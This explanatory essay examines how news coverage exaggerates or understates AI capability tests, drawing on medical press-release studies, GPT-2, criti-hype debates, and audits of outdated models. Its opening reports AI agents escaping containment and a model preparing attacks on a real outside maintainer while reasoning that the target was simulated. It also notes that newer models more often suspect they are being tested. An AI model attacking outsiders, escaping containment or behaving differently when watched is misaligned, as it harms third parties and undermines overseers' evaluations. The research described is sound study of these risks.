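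The word "rogue" also obscures differences between the incidents. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Ciaran Martin, former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, points out that OpenAI's agents found a way out of containment, while AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access. He sees the lack of monitoring as the failure common to both.

### Did the model think its target was real?

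AISI could not tell at first whether Mythos 5 thought the maintainer was part of the exercise. So Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, replayed the incident in a simulation. They stopped the original run just before the model submitted the code, and edited the summary of earlier work that the model would continue from. The edits stated or suggested that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the test. The researchers tested nine levels, from zero to 16 edits, with 25 runs at each.

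After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked separately, that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task, but the attack rate did not fall. Even with 16 edits, the model continued in all 25 runs, though the researchers counted preparing an attack as well as attempting one. When they also added a section telling the model not to attack, it continued in only three of 25 runs. A report that "telling the model its target was real made no difference" is accurate but incomplete, because a direct prohibition usually worked.

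The replay was a simulation, so the model was right if it concluded that its surroundings were fake, but its reasons were often bad. For example, it treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was not human, although many human programmers use such assistants. Järviniemi and colleagues found that every clearly invalid argument of this kind favored the conclusion that would make the attack acceptable, namely that the target was simulated. They call this "motivated reasoning".

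Anthropic came to a similar view of separate incidents in its own cyber tests, though its first account was more reassuring. In July 2026 it said that Claude appeared to have attacked real systems because it believed they were simulated. In a later assessment, Anthropic regretted making such a strong claim about the model's beliefs based on what the model had written. The mental language made the conduct look more innocent in this case, whereas critics of such language usually worry that it makes AI look more sinister than it is. In Anthropic's replays, moderate hints that the internet was real did little to change Mythos 5's actions, but unambiguous evidence stopped it.

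### What the incidents change

It is no longer plausible that models deceive people only when researchers write a story that leads them to. AISI says this was the first time it had seen the risks of autonomy and deception so clearly "without specific prompting, in the real-world". The staged experiments also look more useful as warnings than they did in 2025, because they showed models taking harmful steps towards an assigned goal before models did so against real targets.

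In these incidents, the agents at AISI were trying to solve the challenge they had been given, and those at OpenAI were trying to do well on a test. Their methods were covert and strategic, but neither incident is evidence that the models had a separate goal of their own, such as survival or a secret long-term plan. The incidents also do not show how often models behave this way in ordinary use, because both happened during cybersecurity tests, and AISI had removed safeguards that normally come with the public versions of the models.

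Järviniemi and colleagues ran a larger test of 100 simulated hacking challenges to find out how widespread the behaviour is. They recorded how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Model | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% |
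| GPT-5.5 | 0% |

GPT-6 Astra's figure is hard to interpret because the model correctly wrote in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated. Mythos 5 wrote in only 2% of runs that someone might be testing its conduct, so such suspicions probably did little to restrain it.

The newer Anthropic models attacked far less often, but they were much more likely to suspect that their conduct was being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues cannot tell whether the models have become safer or better at recognising such tests. Before citing the lower rates as proof of improvement, a developer would need to show that they hold when the models do not suspect a test.

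## Where does exaggeration enter between the study and the news?

In health research, much of the exaggeration in the news is already in the press release, and some is in the scientists' own abstract, although people often blame journalists for it. No one appears to have traced exaggeration in this way for tests of dangerous AI capabilities, so the medical evidence is the best available starting point.

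### Three texts compared

*The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) examined 462 press releases that 20 leading UK universities issued in 2011 about published health research. It compared the claims in the releases with those in the journal articles and in 668 news stories about the same studies.

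The researchers counted a press release or news story as exaggerated if it made a stronger claim than the journal article did. They looked for three kinds of exaggeration. The first was advice, which they graded from none to explicit instructions to the reader. The second was causal language about studies that had found only a correlation. On a seven-level scale, a statement that wine "is associated with" cancer ranks below a statement that wine "might increase" the risk, which ranks below a statement that wine does increase it. The third was claims about people based on research in animals or cells.

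| Kind of claim | Releases that exaggerated | Stories that exaggerated when the release did | Stories that exaggerated when the release did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Cause from correlation | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Animals or cells to people | 36% | 86% | 10% |

Each row covers only the studies to which it applies. The row on causal claims, for example, covers 182 releases and 261 stories. About seven in ten of the stories that exaggerated a causal claim followed a release that had already done so, and journalists went beyond the release in the rest. Exaggeration appeared in 81% of stories when the release exaggerated and 18% when it did not, which makes it about four and a half times as likely, although the odds ratio was 20.

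The design can't prove that the releases caused the exaggeration in the news. A press officer and a reporter might make the same mistake about a study of stress and drinking even if the reporter never opened the release. Sumner and colleagues point to other evidence that releases are the main source of science news, including quotes and facts that appear in both releases and stories. That makes a causal explanation likely, but testing it requires an experiment that changes the wording of releases, which researchers have since tried.

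The study also takes the journal article as its baseline, so a press release that repeats an overstatement in the article counts as accurate. Its coding covers only exaggeration, so a story that understates a finding doesn't count as an error.

Scientists also share the blame with press officers, since they usually help draft university releases and approve them before they go out. In a preliminary survey, a surprising number of scientists admitted that their own releases exaggerated.

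### Does exaggeration win more coverage?

A press office might exaggerate because it expects more coverage. In the 2014 study, 57% of releases with exaggerated causal claims led to at least one news story, compared with 50% of the others. The gap was also seven percentage points for exaggerated advice and for exaggerated claims about people. None of these differences was statistically significant, but the confidence interval for causal claims ran from −9 to 22 points, so a moderate advantage is possible.

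Two later studies by the same group also found no reliable advantage in news coverage for exaggerated releases. *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2016) examined 534 releases from leading journals such as *The Lancet* and *Nature*. Releases with exaggerated advice got less coverage than the others (34% against 53%). Those with exaggerated causal claims seemed to get more (66% against 49%), though that difference could be due to chance. But a separate Dutch study of 129 university releases found that exaggerated ones were 1.5 times as likely to make the news (interval 1.02 to 2.04).

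Caveats in press releases do not seem to put journalists off. In their combined university and journal data, Sumner and colleagues found caveats in only about 15% of releases. News outlets covered 48% of the releases that qualified their advice and 56% of those that didn't, but this difference was not evidence that caveats reduced coverage. When a release included a caveat, the odds that a story would include one were more than nine times as high. Press officers may have added caveats mainly to releases they expected to do well anyway, so these results don't rule out that caveats reduce coverage.

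### What the replication changed

*The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2019) repeated the same group's university study with 348 press releases from 2014 and 2015. Two people coded every text, compared with only about a quarter of the texts in the original study.

The result for causal claims was almost identical, with 82% of stories exaggerating when the press release did and 16% when it didn't. For claims about people based on animals or cells, the figures were 72% and 9%. But the link disappeared for advice, with 49% of stories exaggerating when the release did and 60% when it didn't.

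Bratton and colleagues suspect that their definition of exaggerated advice was at fault. If a study links chocolate to a lower risk of disease, a responsible press officer may add a warning not to eat too much. Under their coding rules, that warning counts as exaggeration if it isn't in the journal article. Anyone who codes AI news will have a similar problem, because a reporter who adds a sensible precaution to a story about a hacking test has not necessarily overstated the test's results.

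The share of releases that exaggerated what animal research shows about people fell from 36% to 21%. Many of the universities had by then promised to mention animal research openly in their releases, and Bratton and colleagues think this probably explains the fall. The replication covered the same press offices and newsrooms, so the Dutch study is a better test of whether the pattern holds elsewhere. It also found a strong link between exaggeration in releases and exaggeration in the news.

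### Exaggeration in the abstract

Some exaggeration starts before the press office gets involved. *Misrepresentation of Randomized Controlled Trials in Press Releases and News Coverage* (Yavchitz, Boutron and colleagues, 2012) examined reports of 70 medical trials for "spin", defined as reporting, deliberate or not, that emphasises the benefit of the treatment being tested. For instance, a summary might ignore a disappointing main result and highlight a subgroup of patients who did well.

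Spin appeared in the conclusions of 28 of the 70 abstracts. The press releases for 26 of those 28 trials also contained spin, compared with only seven of the other 42. Of the 41 trials that could be traced into the news, 17 had spin in the abstract, and for 16 of those the same spin appeared in both the release and the news. Press officers or others introduced spin in three of the remaining 24 releases, and the news repeated it each time.

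Yavchitz and colleagues also measured how much press releases might mislead readers. Assessors who read the full articles judged the treatment beneficial in 54% of the trials, while those who saw only the press releases judged it beneficial in 79%. The releases led assessors to overestimate the benefit in 19 cases and underestimate it in three. Overestimates were far more common for trials with fewer than 112 participants (46%, against 9% for the others), and many AI developers' uplift trials have been much smaller than that.

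Spin is partly a matter of judgement, and the two reviewers who coded it agreed only moderately. Even so, the study shows that spin can enter in the abstract itself, so a reporter who summarises the abstract faithfully can still mislead readers. Sumner and colleagues couldn't detect this because they measured everything against the journal article.

### Why AI is a harder case

Scientists run a university study, outside reviewers and an editor examine the paper, and a press office promotes it. A single AI company may build the model, design and run the test, write the system card and publicise the result. Outside testers check some of these results, but many never go through peer review.

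Without a peer-reviewed paper, researchers who wanted to repeat the 2014 study for AI would have to choose another baseline. The obvious choice is the system card, but in the TaskRabbit case OpenAI's card left out the tester's hint and the instruction to hire someone. A story saying that the model thought of hiring a worker would therefore look roughly accurate when compared with the card, but plainly wrong when compared with the Alignment Research Center's fuller record.

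Reporters also have fewer ways to check AI results than medical ones. A health reporter can't repeat a clinical trial, but can ask a specialist who has read the paper and knows similar treatments. When a company announces results from a model it hasn't released, even a specialist may know little more than the reporter. SAN's *AI is evolving faster than the news can tell you what's happening* observes that stories about a new model tend to look alike on different news sites, as one would expect if they all relied on the same announcement.

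It is harder to predict which way claims will be distorted in AI than in medicine. Spin in a drug trial makes the drug look better. A company that announces a dangerous capability is also advertising a powerful model, but the same company may want the model to look safe when it asks customers or regulators to accept it. A study of AI news would therefore have to look for understatement as carefully as exaggeration.

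In AI, too, *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* (2024) holds the research community largely responsible for hype, which it defines as performance claims, "capability narratives" or descriptions of systems that lack empirical or rigorous theoretical support. This definition covers unsupported claims of danger as well as usefulness. The paper argues for this view of where hype comes from, but doesn't provide a count like those from medicine.

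### What studies of AI news have measured

Most large studies of AI news measure its subject or tone. The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* describes a 2018 study of UK outlets in which nearly 60% of AI articles centred on industry products, initiatives or announcements. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities.

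More recent work suggests that it matters whom reporters quote. Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026), in *Disappointment or hype?*, analysed 208 articles from *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and *The Wall Street Journal*. Of the articles that quoted only people with a stake in the AI product discussed, 71% emphasised benefits. The share was 46% among articles that also quoted others, and 12% among those that quoted no one with a stake. Reporters may choose sources to suit the story they plan to write, so the quotes don't necessarily cause the difference.

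Exaggerated optimism was rare, and articles more often described AI as a disappointment. However, the articles date from July 2021 to June 2022, before ChatGPT and before most of the demonstrations that now make headlines. *Less hype, more drama*, a University of Manchester study of three newspapers in the United States, the Netherlands and Brazil, covers a later period, up to September 2023. It also found less hype than critics had assumed, though the newspapers tended to treat AI's spread as inevitable and often compared AI to nuclear weapons.

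Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, used language models to identify the moral of 8,924 articles about AI from four regions, published between January 2022 and September 2024. North American outlets were the most likely to draw a cautionary lesson. But these outlets were even more negative about other subjects, with 41% of those articles negative compared with about 33% of their AI articles. After Piper and Pearman adjusted for the outlets' general negativity, the gap in cautionary lessons between North America and the other regions shrank from 15.1 to 5.0 percentage points. Some shrinkage was to be expected, since a story with a cautionary moral is also likely to have a negative tone.

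These results count against the idea that North American reporters are unusually alarmist about AI. They don't show whether the stories were accurate, because an article about a hacking test can be right or wrong whether its tone is gloomy or cheerful.

Other studies have the same limit. *The Artificial Intelligence Narrative* covers topics such as sentiment, sources and themes in 20,581 headlines from August 2024 to July 2025. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) counts how often news outlets mention each type of AI risk, and finds differences between countries for every type except privacy and security. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) reports that earlier research on AI news hadn't engaged with AI risks.

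No published study appears to compare news stories about dangerous capability tests with the tests themselves, so the evidence consists of individual cases, in which distortion entered at different stages. It began in the system card for the TaskRabbit run, in the abstract for the computer-based trial of novices, and in the BBC's headline for the blackmail test. Such cases attract attention because something went wrong, so they can't show how often each kind of error occurs.

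### GPT-2 and the "too dangerous" headline

An early dispute about danger and publicity concerned GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced on February 14, 2019. OpenAI said in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it would publish only a much smaller version because of "concerns about malicious applications of the technology", such as fake news, impersonation and spam.

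The evidence was mostly sample texts. OpenAI acknowledged that it had chosen them by hand and that getting a good one usually took a few tries. On familiar topics, the model wrote something reasonable about half the time. It also made odd mistakes, such as describing fires burning under water. OpenAI called its decision an experiment and said it was "not sure that it is the right decision today".

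Many headlines described GPT-2 as too dangerous to release, but OpenAI's announcement didn't. When the company published the full model nine months later, The Verge still attributed that description to OpenAI in its headline, *OpenAI has published the text-generating AI it said was too dangerous to share*.

The Next Web's *Who's afraid of OpenAI's big bad text generator* blames both reporters and OpenAI. Reporters wrote detailed articles under misleading headlines. But OpenAI had emailed selected journalists in advance. Half of the email was about GPT-2 and half was about the ethics of releasing such models, which made it easy to mistake a general worry for a finding about GPT-2. OpenAI's representatives later said they hadn't known the model to be dangerous but weren't sure it was safe. Matt Gardner, a researcher, complained that journalists had received early access while no researchers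 he knew of had seen the large model.

In this case the announcement included the caveats, and the worst exaggeration entered with the headlines. OpenAI still bears some responsibility, because it drew attention to a danger it had barely tested. The digital rights group EFF criticised OpenAI for hinting at dangers without backing them up. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* defended the decision to withhold the full model, on the ground that developers should consider how people might misuse a model before releasing it.

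OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 in stages, ending with the full model in November 2019. It said then that it had "seen no strong evidence of misuse so far", although researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies. In a survey by Cornell University, people gave the full model's writing a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for a version half its size, so releasing the full model seemed to add little danger.

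The lack of observed misuse over the nine months is some evidence that the immediate danger was modest, since the smaller versions were public and produced fairly similar text. But it doesn't settle whether the caution was justified, because the strongest version was unavailable for most of that time and OpenAI acknowledged that it couldn't know of every threat.

### Are warnings a form of advertising?

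In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, describes GPT-2 as the start of a pattern he calls "scare, hype, release." He notes that several people behind the GPT-2 announcement now run Anthropic. In April 2026, Anthropic presented its Mythos model as too dangerous for general release. The company's valuation then rose, and about two months later it released a version with safeguards.

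Some critics call this kind of exaggeration "criti-hype". *Tech Bros Cry Wolf* (Jones, 2026), an essay for the campaign group Pull the Plug, defines the term as exaggerated self-criticism that promotes the power of a technology. Jones says that journalists repeat executives' estimates of catastrophe without asking for evidence, and that people then no longer know which warnings to believe. Jones still describes AI-built bioweapons and attacks on infrastructure as serious risks.

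A sincere company would follow much the same sequence Marcus describes, warning people about a risky model, holding it back while building safeguards, and then releasing it. To tell whether a company was sincere, outsiders would need to know whether the safeguards dealt with the danger, or whether the company had knowingly overstated it. They couldn't tell from a rise in valuation, because investors also respond to revenue and real product improvements.

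Jones goes too far in claiming that none of the industry's warnings, including those about loss of control, has come true. The break-in at Hugging Face three months before the essay appeared was a loss of control, though it was far short of a catastrophe.

In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (October 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander replies to three versions of the advertising argument. Companies might stress danger to make their products seem powerful, to distract people from present harms such as plagiarism, or to bring about regulation that only large firms can afford. He considers all three "clearly false".

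Alexander's first reason is that experts with no stake in the companies are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics, more than half put the chance of human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power at 10% or higher. Geoffrey Hinton left Google to warn people about AI, and other researchers have given up valuable shares in AI companies to do the same. Alexander also points out that some company leaders held these views before they had anything to sell. Dario Amodei, now head of Anthropic, was debating the risks of superintelligence in 2013, when he didn't work in technology. Finally, Alexander argues that the supposed plot would be a very foolish business strategy.

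Events in June 2026 lend the last point some support. Ars Technica's *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026) reports that the US government had barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest models, and that some technologists blamed the company's own warnings. A Financial Times analysis found that about five in every 1,000 words in Anthropic's public statements that year concerned risk, regulation or restrictions, eight times OpenAI's rate. Warnings can hurt the company that issues them, but they may still have been intended as marketing.

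Alexander makes a strong case that executives did not invent their fears to raise share prices. His evidence is less relevant to how a company presents a particular test. An executive can sincerely fear extinction and still approve a post that leaves out failed runs or human help. The scientists in the 2014 study presumably believed in their research too, and many of them approved press releases that exaggerated it. A survey about the long-term future also can't show whether a model can break into a bank today.

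Marcus can also make his argument without alleging a conspiracy. If dramatic announcements bring attention and investment, companies may publish more of them without anyone planning to deceive. Alexander's reply does little to rebut this weaker version, though Marcus would need evidence that the announcements are exaggerated.

### Motive and truth

Evidence about a company's motives can't show whether its model has a dangerous capability, because a company can profit from a true warning or sincerely issue a false one. Marcus wrote in *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown* that "to a certain degree, I feel that we were played", but he still accepted that the demonstration was a proof of concept and a reason to improve regulation.

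A company's motives can help readers decide what to check. A company that gains from appearing powerful may be tempted to leave out failures, report only the best of many runs, or describe assisted work as autonomous. One that wants permission to release a model may be tempted to test it with a small token budget. Readers can check for these problems without first deciding whether the company is honest.

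A financial interest is also a less reliable warning sign than it seems. In the study by Yavchitz and colleagues, 45% of press releases about trials with commercial funding contained spin, compared with 49% of the others. The study covered only 70 trials, so it could have missed a real difference, but spin in the abstract predicted spin in the press release far better than the funding source did.

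Critics have interests too. Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos* reports that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, accused Anthropic of marketing through fear. The two companies compete for the same customers. Yann LeCun, who mocked the caution over GPT-2 and is still unworried about extinction, runs an AI company worth $3 billion. Pull the Plug's essay appears beside an appeal to join a march. Marcus has long argued publicly that current AI is overrated, so later results could help or hurt his reputation.

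Some writers disclose such connections. KDnuggets' *OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), which discusses the accusation that OpenAI wanted hype, mentions its author's past internship at the company. Disclosure helps readers judge what a writer might have left out, but they still need the test conditions and results to judge the claim about the model.

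## How does reporting make AI look weaker than it is?

The studies of medical news did not count understatement. In AI research, it often starts when researchers test an old or cheap model and then draw a conclusion about "AI" in general. In *Frontier Lag*, David Gringras and Misha Salahshoor audited 18,574 papers that evaluate language models. The typical paper tested a model well behind the best one available at the time, and about half of the abstracts generalised to AI as a whole.

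### How far behind are the tested models?

Gringras and Salahshoor began their audit with 112,303 papers from OpenAlex, a research database, most of them published between January 2022 and April 2026. They kept those that tested a named model on an applied task, such as diagnosis or coding, and reported a numerical result. They used a language model to label every paper from its title and abstract, and checked its labels against their own coding of 231 papers.

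To compare models, they used the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. The research group Epoch AI set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. A score means nothing by itself, but the difference between two scores shows how far apart the models are. For each paper, the audit calculated

gap = ECI of the best public model at the time of the test − ECI of the best model in the paper

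The median gap between the models researchers tested and the best available was 10.45 points, just over half the distance between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Epoch AI finds that the best models have gained about 14 points a year since September 2024, so the gap is roughly nine months of progress. In about 17% of the papers, researchers tested the best model available. The gap grew by about 4 points with each publication year, because the best models improved faster than the ones researchers tested.

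These figures depend heavily on when the tests took place, and only 18.4% of the papers available in full give a date. For the rest, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed that testing happened 180 days before publication. In the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model with a score, the median gap was only 3.52 points. This gap may be smaller because researchers who record their dates choose better models, or because 180 days is too short an estimate for the other papers. Assuming a full year reduces the overall median to 3.83.

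But people read a paper after it comes out, when newer models are available. Assuming no delay between testing and publication is closer to a reader's position, and it gives a median gap of about 15 points in the audit.

*The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (Iacono, 2026), a much smaller audit, also found a long delay. It examined 40 studies that appeared over one year. The median age of the newest model in each study was 395 days for journal articles and 56 days for preprints, which researchers post without waiting for peer review. Iacono picked the studies for variety, so these figures may not be typical of the field.

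### An old model, a cheap version, unreported settings

Gringras and Salahshoor trace the gap to three sources.

| Source | Example | What the audit found |
|---|---|---|
| An old model | A 2026 paper tests GPT-4 | GPT-4o and GPT-4 were the most common main models in papers from early 2026 |
| A cheaper version | A paper tests GPT-4o mini when GPT-4o is available | Where a better version existed, the median gap was 12.63 points |
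| Unreported settings | A paper does not say whether the model's reasoning mode was on | 2.2% of abstracts and 21.2% of full texts gave this setting |

The figure for cheaper versions is sensitive to a one-day difference in a release date. Of the 4,014 papers it covers, 2,588 compare GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4. The audit treats two models as versions of the same generation if they were released at most 90 days apart, and it lists these two as exactly 90 days apart. OpenAI's own release date for GPT-4 makes the gap 91 days, which excludes the pair and lowers the median to 8.54.

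Reasoning mode lets a model work through a problem at length before it answers, which can change its score considerably. Only 5.6% of the papers on models that can use tools report whether the model had access to any. Readers can't tell whether an unreported setting or token budget was a good one.

These problems can occur together. Gringras and Salahshoor counted papers whose best model was at least 12 points behind, whose settings were basic or unreported, and whose abstract generalised to AI without any comparison with human performance. In medicine, law, education and scientific reasoning, 8.9% of papers met all three conditions. The share rises to 36.8% if the third condition requires either generalising or lacking a human comparison, rather than both.

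### From one model to "AI"

An estimated 52.5% (95% confidence interval 47.3% to 57.9%) of abstracts stated their conclusions about AI or language models in general, and the odds of this rose by about 23% with each year of publication. In Iacono's example, a report that GPT-4o scored 68% in September 2024 will always be true, but "large language models achieve 68%" may be out of date within months.

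Generalising can be reasonable if a study tests many of the best models. The audit's count doesn't separate such studies from those that tested one weak model.

Gringras and Salahshoor describe a hypothetical clinical study to show how a limited test turns into a sweeping headline. Researchers test GPT-4o mini, a cheaper version of an old model, with a plain prompt and without reasoning mode, tools or web search. It does badly, and they conclude in the abstract that "LLMs fail at clinical diagnosis". A newspaper then reports that "AI fails at clinical diagnosis". A doctor who reads both decides that language models can't diagnose patients, and other papers and policy documents cite the finding.

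Everyone in this story behaved fairly reasonably, and the test result may be correct. The error comes from leaving out which model the researchers tested and how they tested it. The audit did not follow any real paper from abstract to headline, so it does not show how often this error occurs.

### Distance from the best model is not error

A conclusion drawn from tests of an old model can still hold for new ones. Gringras and Salahshoor did not repeat any of the tests with better models, so they don't know how many of the papers' conclusions would change.

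The researchers had also planned to test whether papers with negative conclusions used models further behind than papers with positive ones did, which would suggest a slant against AI. The difference was −0.29 points, with an interval from −0.79 to 0.20, which does not confirm a slant but makes a large one unlikely. But delay weakens negative conclusions more than positive ones, because a newer model may succeed where an older one failed.

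Most of the papers are not about dangerous capabilities. Developers usually test for those capabilities on their newest models before release, so old models are less of a problem in those tests. Weak or unreported settings can still make the results too low. The index also covers only public models, and a company may have a stronger one it has not released.

### Did the reported limits last?

In early 2025, the cybersecurity company Forescout tested more than 50 models on two tasks that required finding a flaw in a short piece of code and two that required writing a working attack. Most models failed the attack tasks. Infosecurity Magazine's *LLMs Fall Short in Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation* and Enterprise Security Tech's *AI Can't Hack It—Yet* (2025) both reported the results as a limit of language models in general.

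The failure rates were a poor guide to the danger because they gave weak models the same weight as strong ones. The models tested included free chatbots advertised to criminals and an open model of only 132 megabytes. An attacker needs just one model that works, and at least two commercial models had solved even the harder attack task with a researcher guiding them. Forescout warned that models had improved noticeably during the three months of testing and that better prompting might have produced better results. Enterprise Security Tech's headline conveyed some of that warning with the word "Yet".

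Forescout repeated the four tasks in 2026 with eight newer models.

| Task | Failed in 2025 | Did not succeed in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a flaw, first task | 48% | 0 of 8 |
| Finding a flaw, second task | 55% | 0 of 8 |
| Writing an attack, easier task | 66% | 4 of 8 |
| Writing an attack, harder task | 93% | 6 of 8 |

The 2025 headlines were out of date within about a year. In a separate test on real software, Claude Opus 4.6 found a serious flaw that Forescout's analysts had missed.

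Forescout's summary of the second round of tests overstates the progress. It says 93% of models failed to write attacks a year earlier and half now succeed, but the 93% failed the harder task and the half succeeded at the easier one. The second round also left out criminal chatbots and used agents that could run code, while in 2025 a researcher had to carry out the models' instructions. One of the eight models refused both attack tasks, so its failures are weak evidence of its ability. Infosecurity Magazine's *Commercial AI Models Show Rapid Gains in Vulnerability Research* repeats the comparison and says the research tested 50 models, which was true only of the first round.

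A medical trial resembles the hypothetical clinical study, but the limit it found may last longer. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK written medical scenarios. Some could ask GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+ for help, while the control group could use whatever they normally used at home. When the models were given the full scenarios and worked alone, they named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the models named one in fewer than 34.5% of cases, significantly worse than the control group.

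The University of Oxford said in its press release that "AI just isn't ready to take on the role of the physician". The headline of AFP's *AI chatbots give bad health advice, research finds* (2026) made a broader claim. By then GPT-4o was almost two years old, and OpenAI had released GPT-5 six months earlier. Nature Asia's *Medicine* (2026), a press release from the journal's publisher, said more cautiously that language models "may not" help the public make better decisions. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* named the models and explained that people had trouble getting useful advice from them.

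AFP's headline has some basis, because only 34% of the conditions the models suggested in conversation were correct, and two people who described similar symptoms of a brain haemorrhage got opposite advice. Reuters' *Oxford study shows AI no better than other methods for patients* (2026) is accurate about choosing what to do next and slightly favourable to AI about naming the condition.

A stronger model would not necessarily solve the problem, because people often left out important symptoms or ignored correct suggestions. Better models might ask more questions, but that would need to be tested with real users. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, a 2025 trial with 9,691 patients in Kenya, also found no significant benefit when health workers had a language model's help. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose health workers had that help and 2.0%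 of patients whose health workers did not. The interval for the adjusted odds ratio ran from 0.55 to 1.08, so a useful benefit is still possible.

The format of a test can also make a model look less capable than it is. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a study in which ChatGPT Health, a consumer product, recommended care that was not urgent enough in 51.6% of clear emergencies. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) tested eleven model configurations in six formats. With the original study's prompts, six models made this error in 17% of the emergencies tested, always in the same asthma scenario. In another set of tests, three models often failed when they had to choose from a list, but recommended the emergency department when they could answer in their own words. The original finding may still be right about ChatGPT Health, but it isn't a reliable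 estimate for AI in general.

### What understatement costs

The main harm from understating dangerous capabilities is lost time. Companies that tie their safeguards to test scores will introduce those safeguards late if the scores are too low. Governments and security teams also need months to hire people, write rules and repair old systems. At 14 points a year, the 15-point gap at publication is about a year of progress, so an official who takes a typical paper as current may start preparing a year late.

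By then the capability may also be harder to control. Epoch AI reports that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have been about 8 points behind the best closed ones. If a paper tested a model 10 points behind the best closed ones, criminals can already run a stronger model on their own computers, where no company can monitor them or cut off their access.

The number of new software flaws surprised security planners in 2026, although nobody has shown that understated research caused the surprise. In June, Gamblin and Leverett (2026) reported in *The 2026 Vulnerability Forecast Update* that 46.3% more flaws had been published than they had forecast for the security association FIRST. They raised their estimate for the year to about 66,000 and said that discovery with AI had made such a high number more likely. This was still within the range they had originally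 considered possible, which went up to 100,000. Forescout's head of research said in ITPro's *Brace yourselves for a vulnerability explosion, Forescout warns* that many organisations could struggle to keep up.

Understatement can also lead to exaggeration later. In 2025, some models could already hack with help. Someone who read that year that AI couldn't hack, and in 2026 that half of models could, might think the ability had appeared suddenly. An official who knew what models could do with help in 2025 would have had a year to prepare.

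## What do replication failures teach about first reports?

Reports of AI's limits often go out of date because models improve, but a first report can also be wrong on the day it appears. When researchers repeat published studies in psychology and the social sciences, about half of the results hold up, and the effects they find are typically half the original size or less. Newspapers favour first results and rarely tell readers when later studies contradict them.

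### Repeating published studies

A replication tests an earlier finding with new evidence. In *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science*, the Open Science Collaboration (2015) repeated 100 studies from three leading psychology journals. Its 270 researchers used the original materials where they could, asked the original authors to review their plans, and published those plans before collecting data.

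*Evaluating the replicability of social science experiments in Nature and Science* (Camerer, Dreber Almenberg and colleagues, 2018) repeated 21 experiments with samples about five times as large as the originals. The largest of the three projects is *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), part of a programme run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. It covers 164 papers from 54 journals, in fields including economics, education and political science.

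| Project | Results that held up | Size of the effect (as a correlation, where given) |
|---|---|---|
| Open Science Collaboration | 36% | Mean fell from 0.40 to 0.20 |
| Camerer and colleagues | 62% | Fell by about half |
| *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* | 49% | Median fell from 0.25 to 0.10 |

In this table, a result held up if the replication found a statistically significant effect in the same direction. Bad luck can't explain the failures in psychology. If all 97 positive findings had been real and accurately measured, about 89 should have held up, but only 35 did.

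A failed replication doesn't prove that the original was wrong, because the new study may differ in some way that matters or miss a real effect by chance. The success rate also depends on how researchers define success. The 2026 project tried 13 definitions and got rates from 28.6% to 74.8%. The highest rate comes from combining the new data with the original data, so it partly counts the original evidence twice. These results wouldn't support a headline that half of social science is false.

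In the psychology project, the strength of the original evidence predicted replication better than the expertise of the original team did. Results with a *p*-value below 0.001 replicated 63% of the time, compared with 18% for those that only just reached significance. Surprising results replicated less often than unsurprising ones. Camerer and colleagues found that other researchers could often predict which experiments would replicate, so a reporter may learn a lot by asking an outside specialist whether a new result is believable.

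### Why first results shrink

Estimates from small samples vary widely around the true value, and only the larger estimates reach statistical significance. If journals publish mainly significant results, the published effects will be too large on average. The 2026 project estimated that 89.6% of the claims in a sample of 200 papers were statistically significant.

*Why Most Biomedical Findings Echoed by Newspapers Turn Out to be False* (Gonon, Konsman and colleagues, 2012) describes a typical case. A 1996 study found a gene variant in 49% of children with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) and 21% of healthy children. Later meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, put the figures at 23% and 17%, so the link was real but much weaker than it first appeared.

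Flexible analysis can have the same effect. Researchers have to decide which participants to exclude, which outcome to emphasise and which statistical model to use. If they try several options and report the one that gives the clearest result, they are more likely to report something false, even if each option is defensible.

For *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), at least five analysts independently reanalysed the data from each of 100 published studies. Only 34% of the reanalyses gave almost the same effect size as the original. But 74% reached the same conclusion, 24% found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2% found the opposite.

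### How selection inflates a test score

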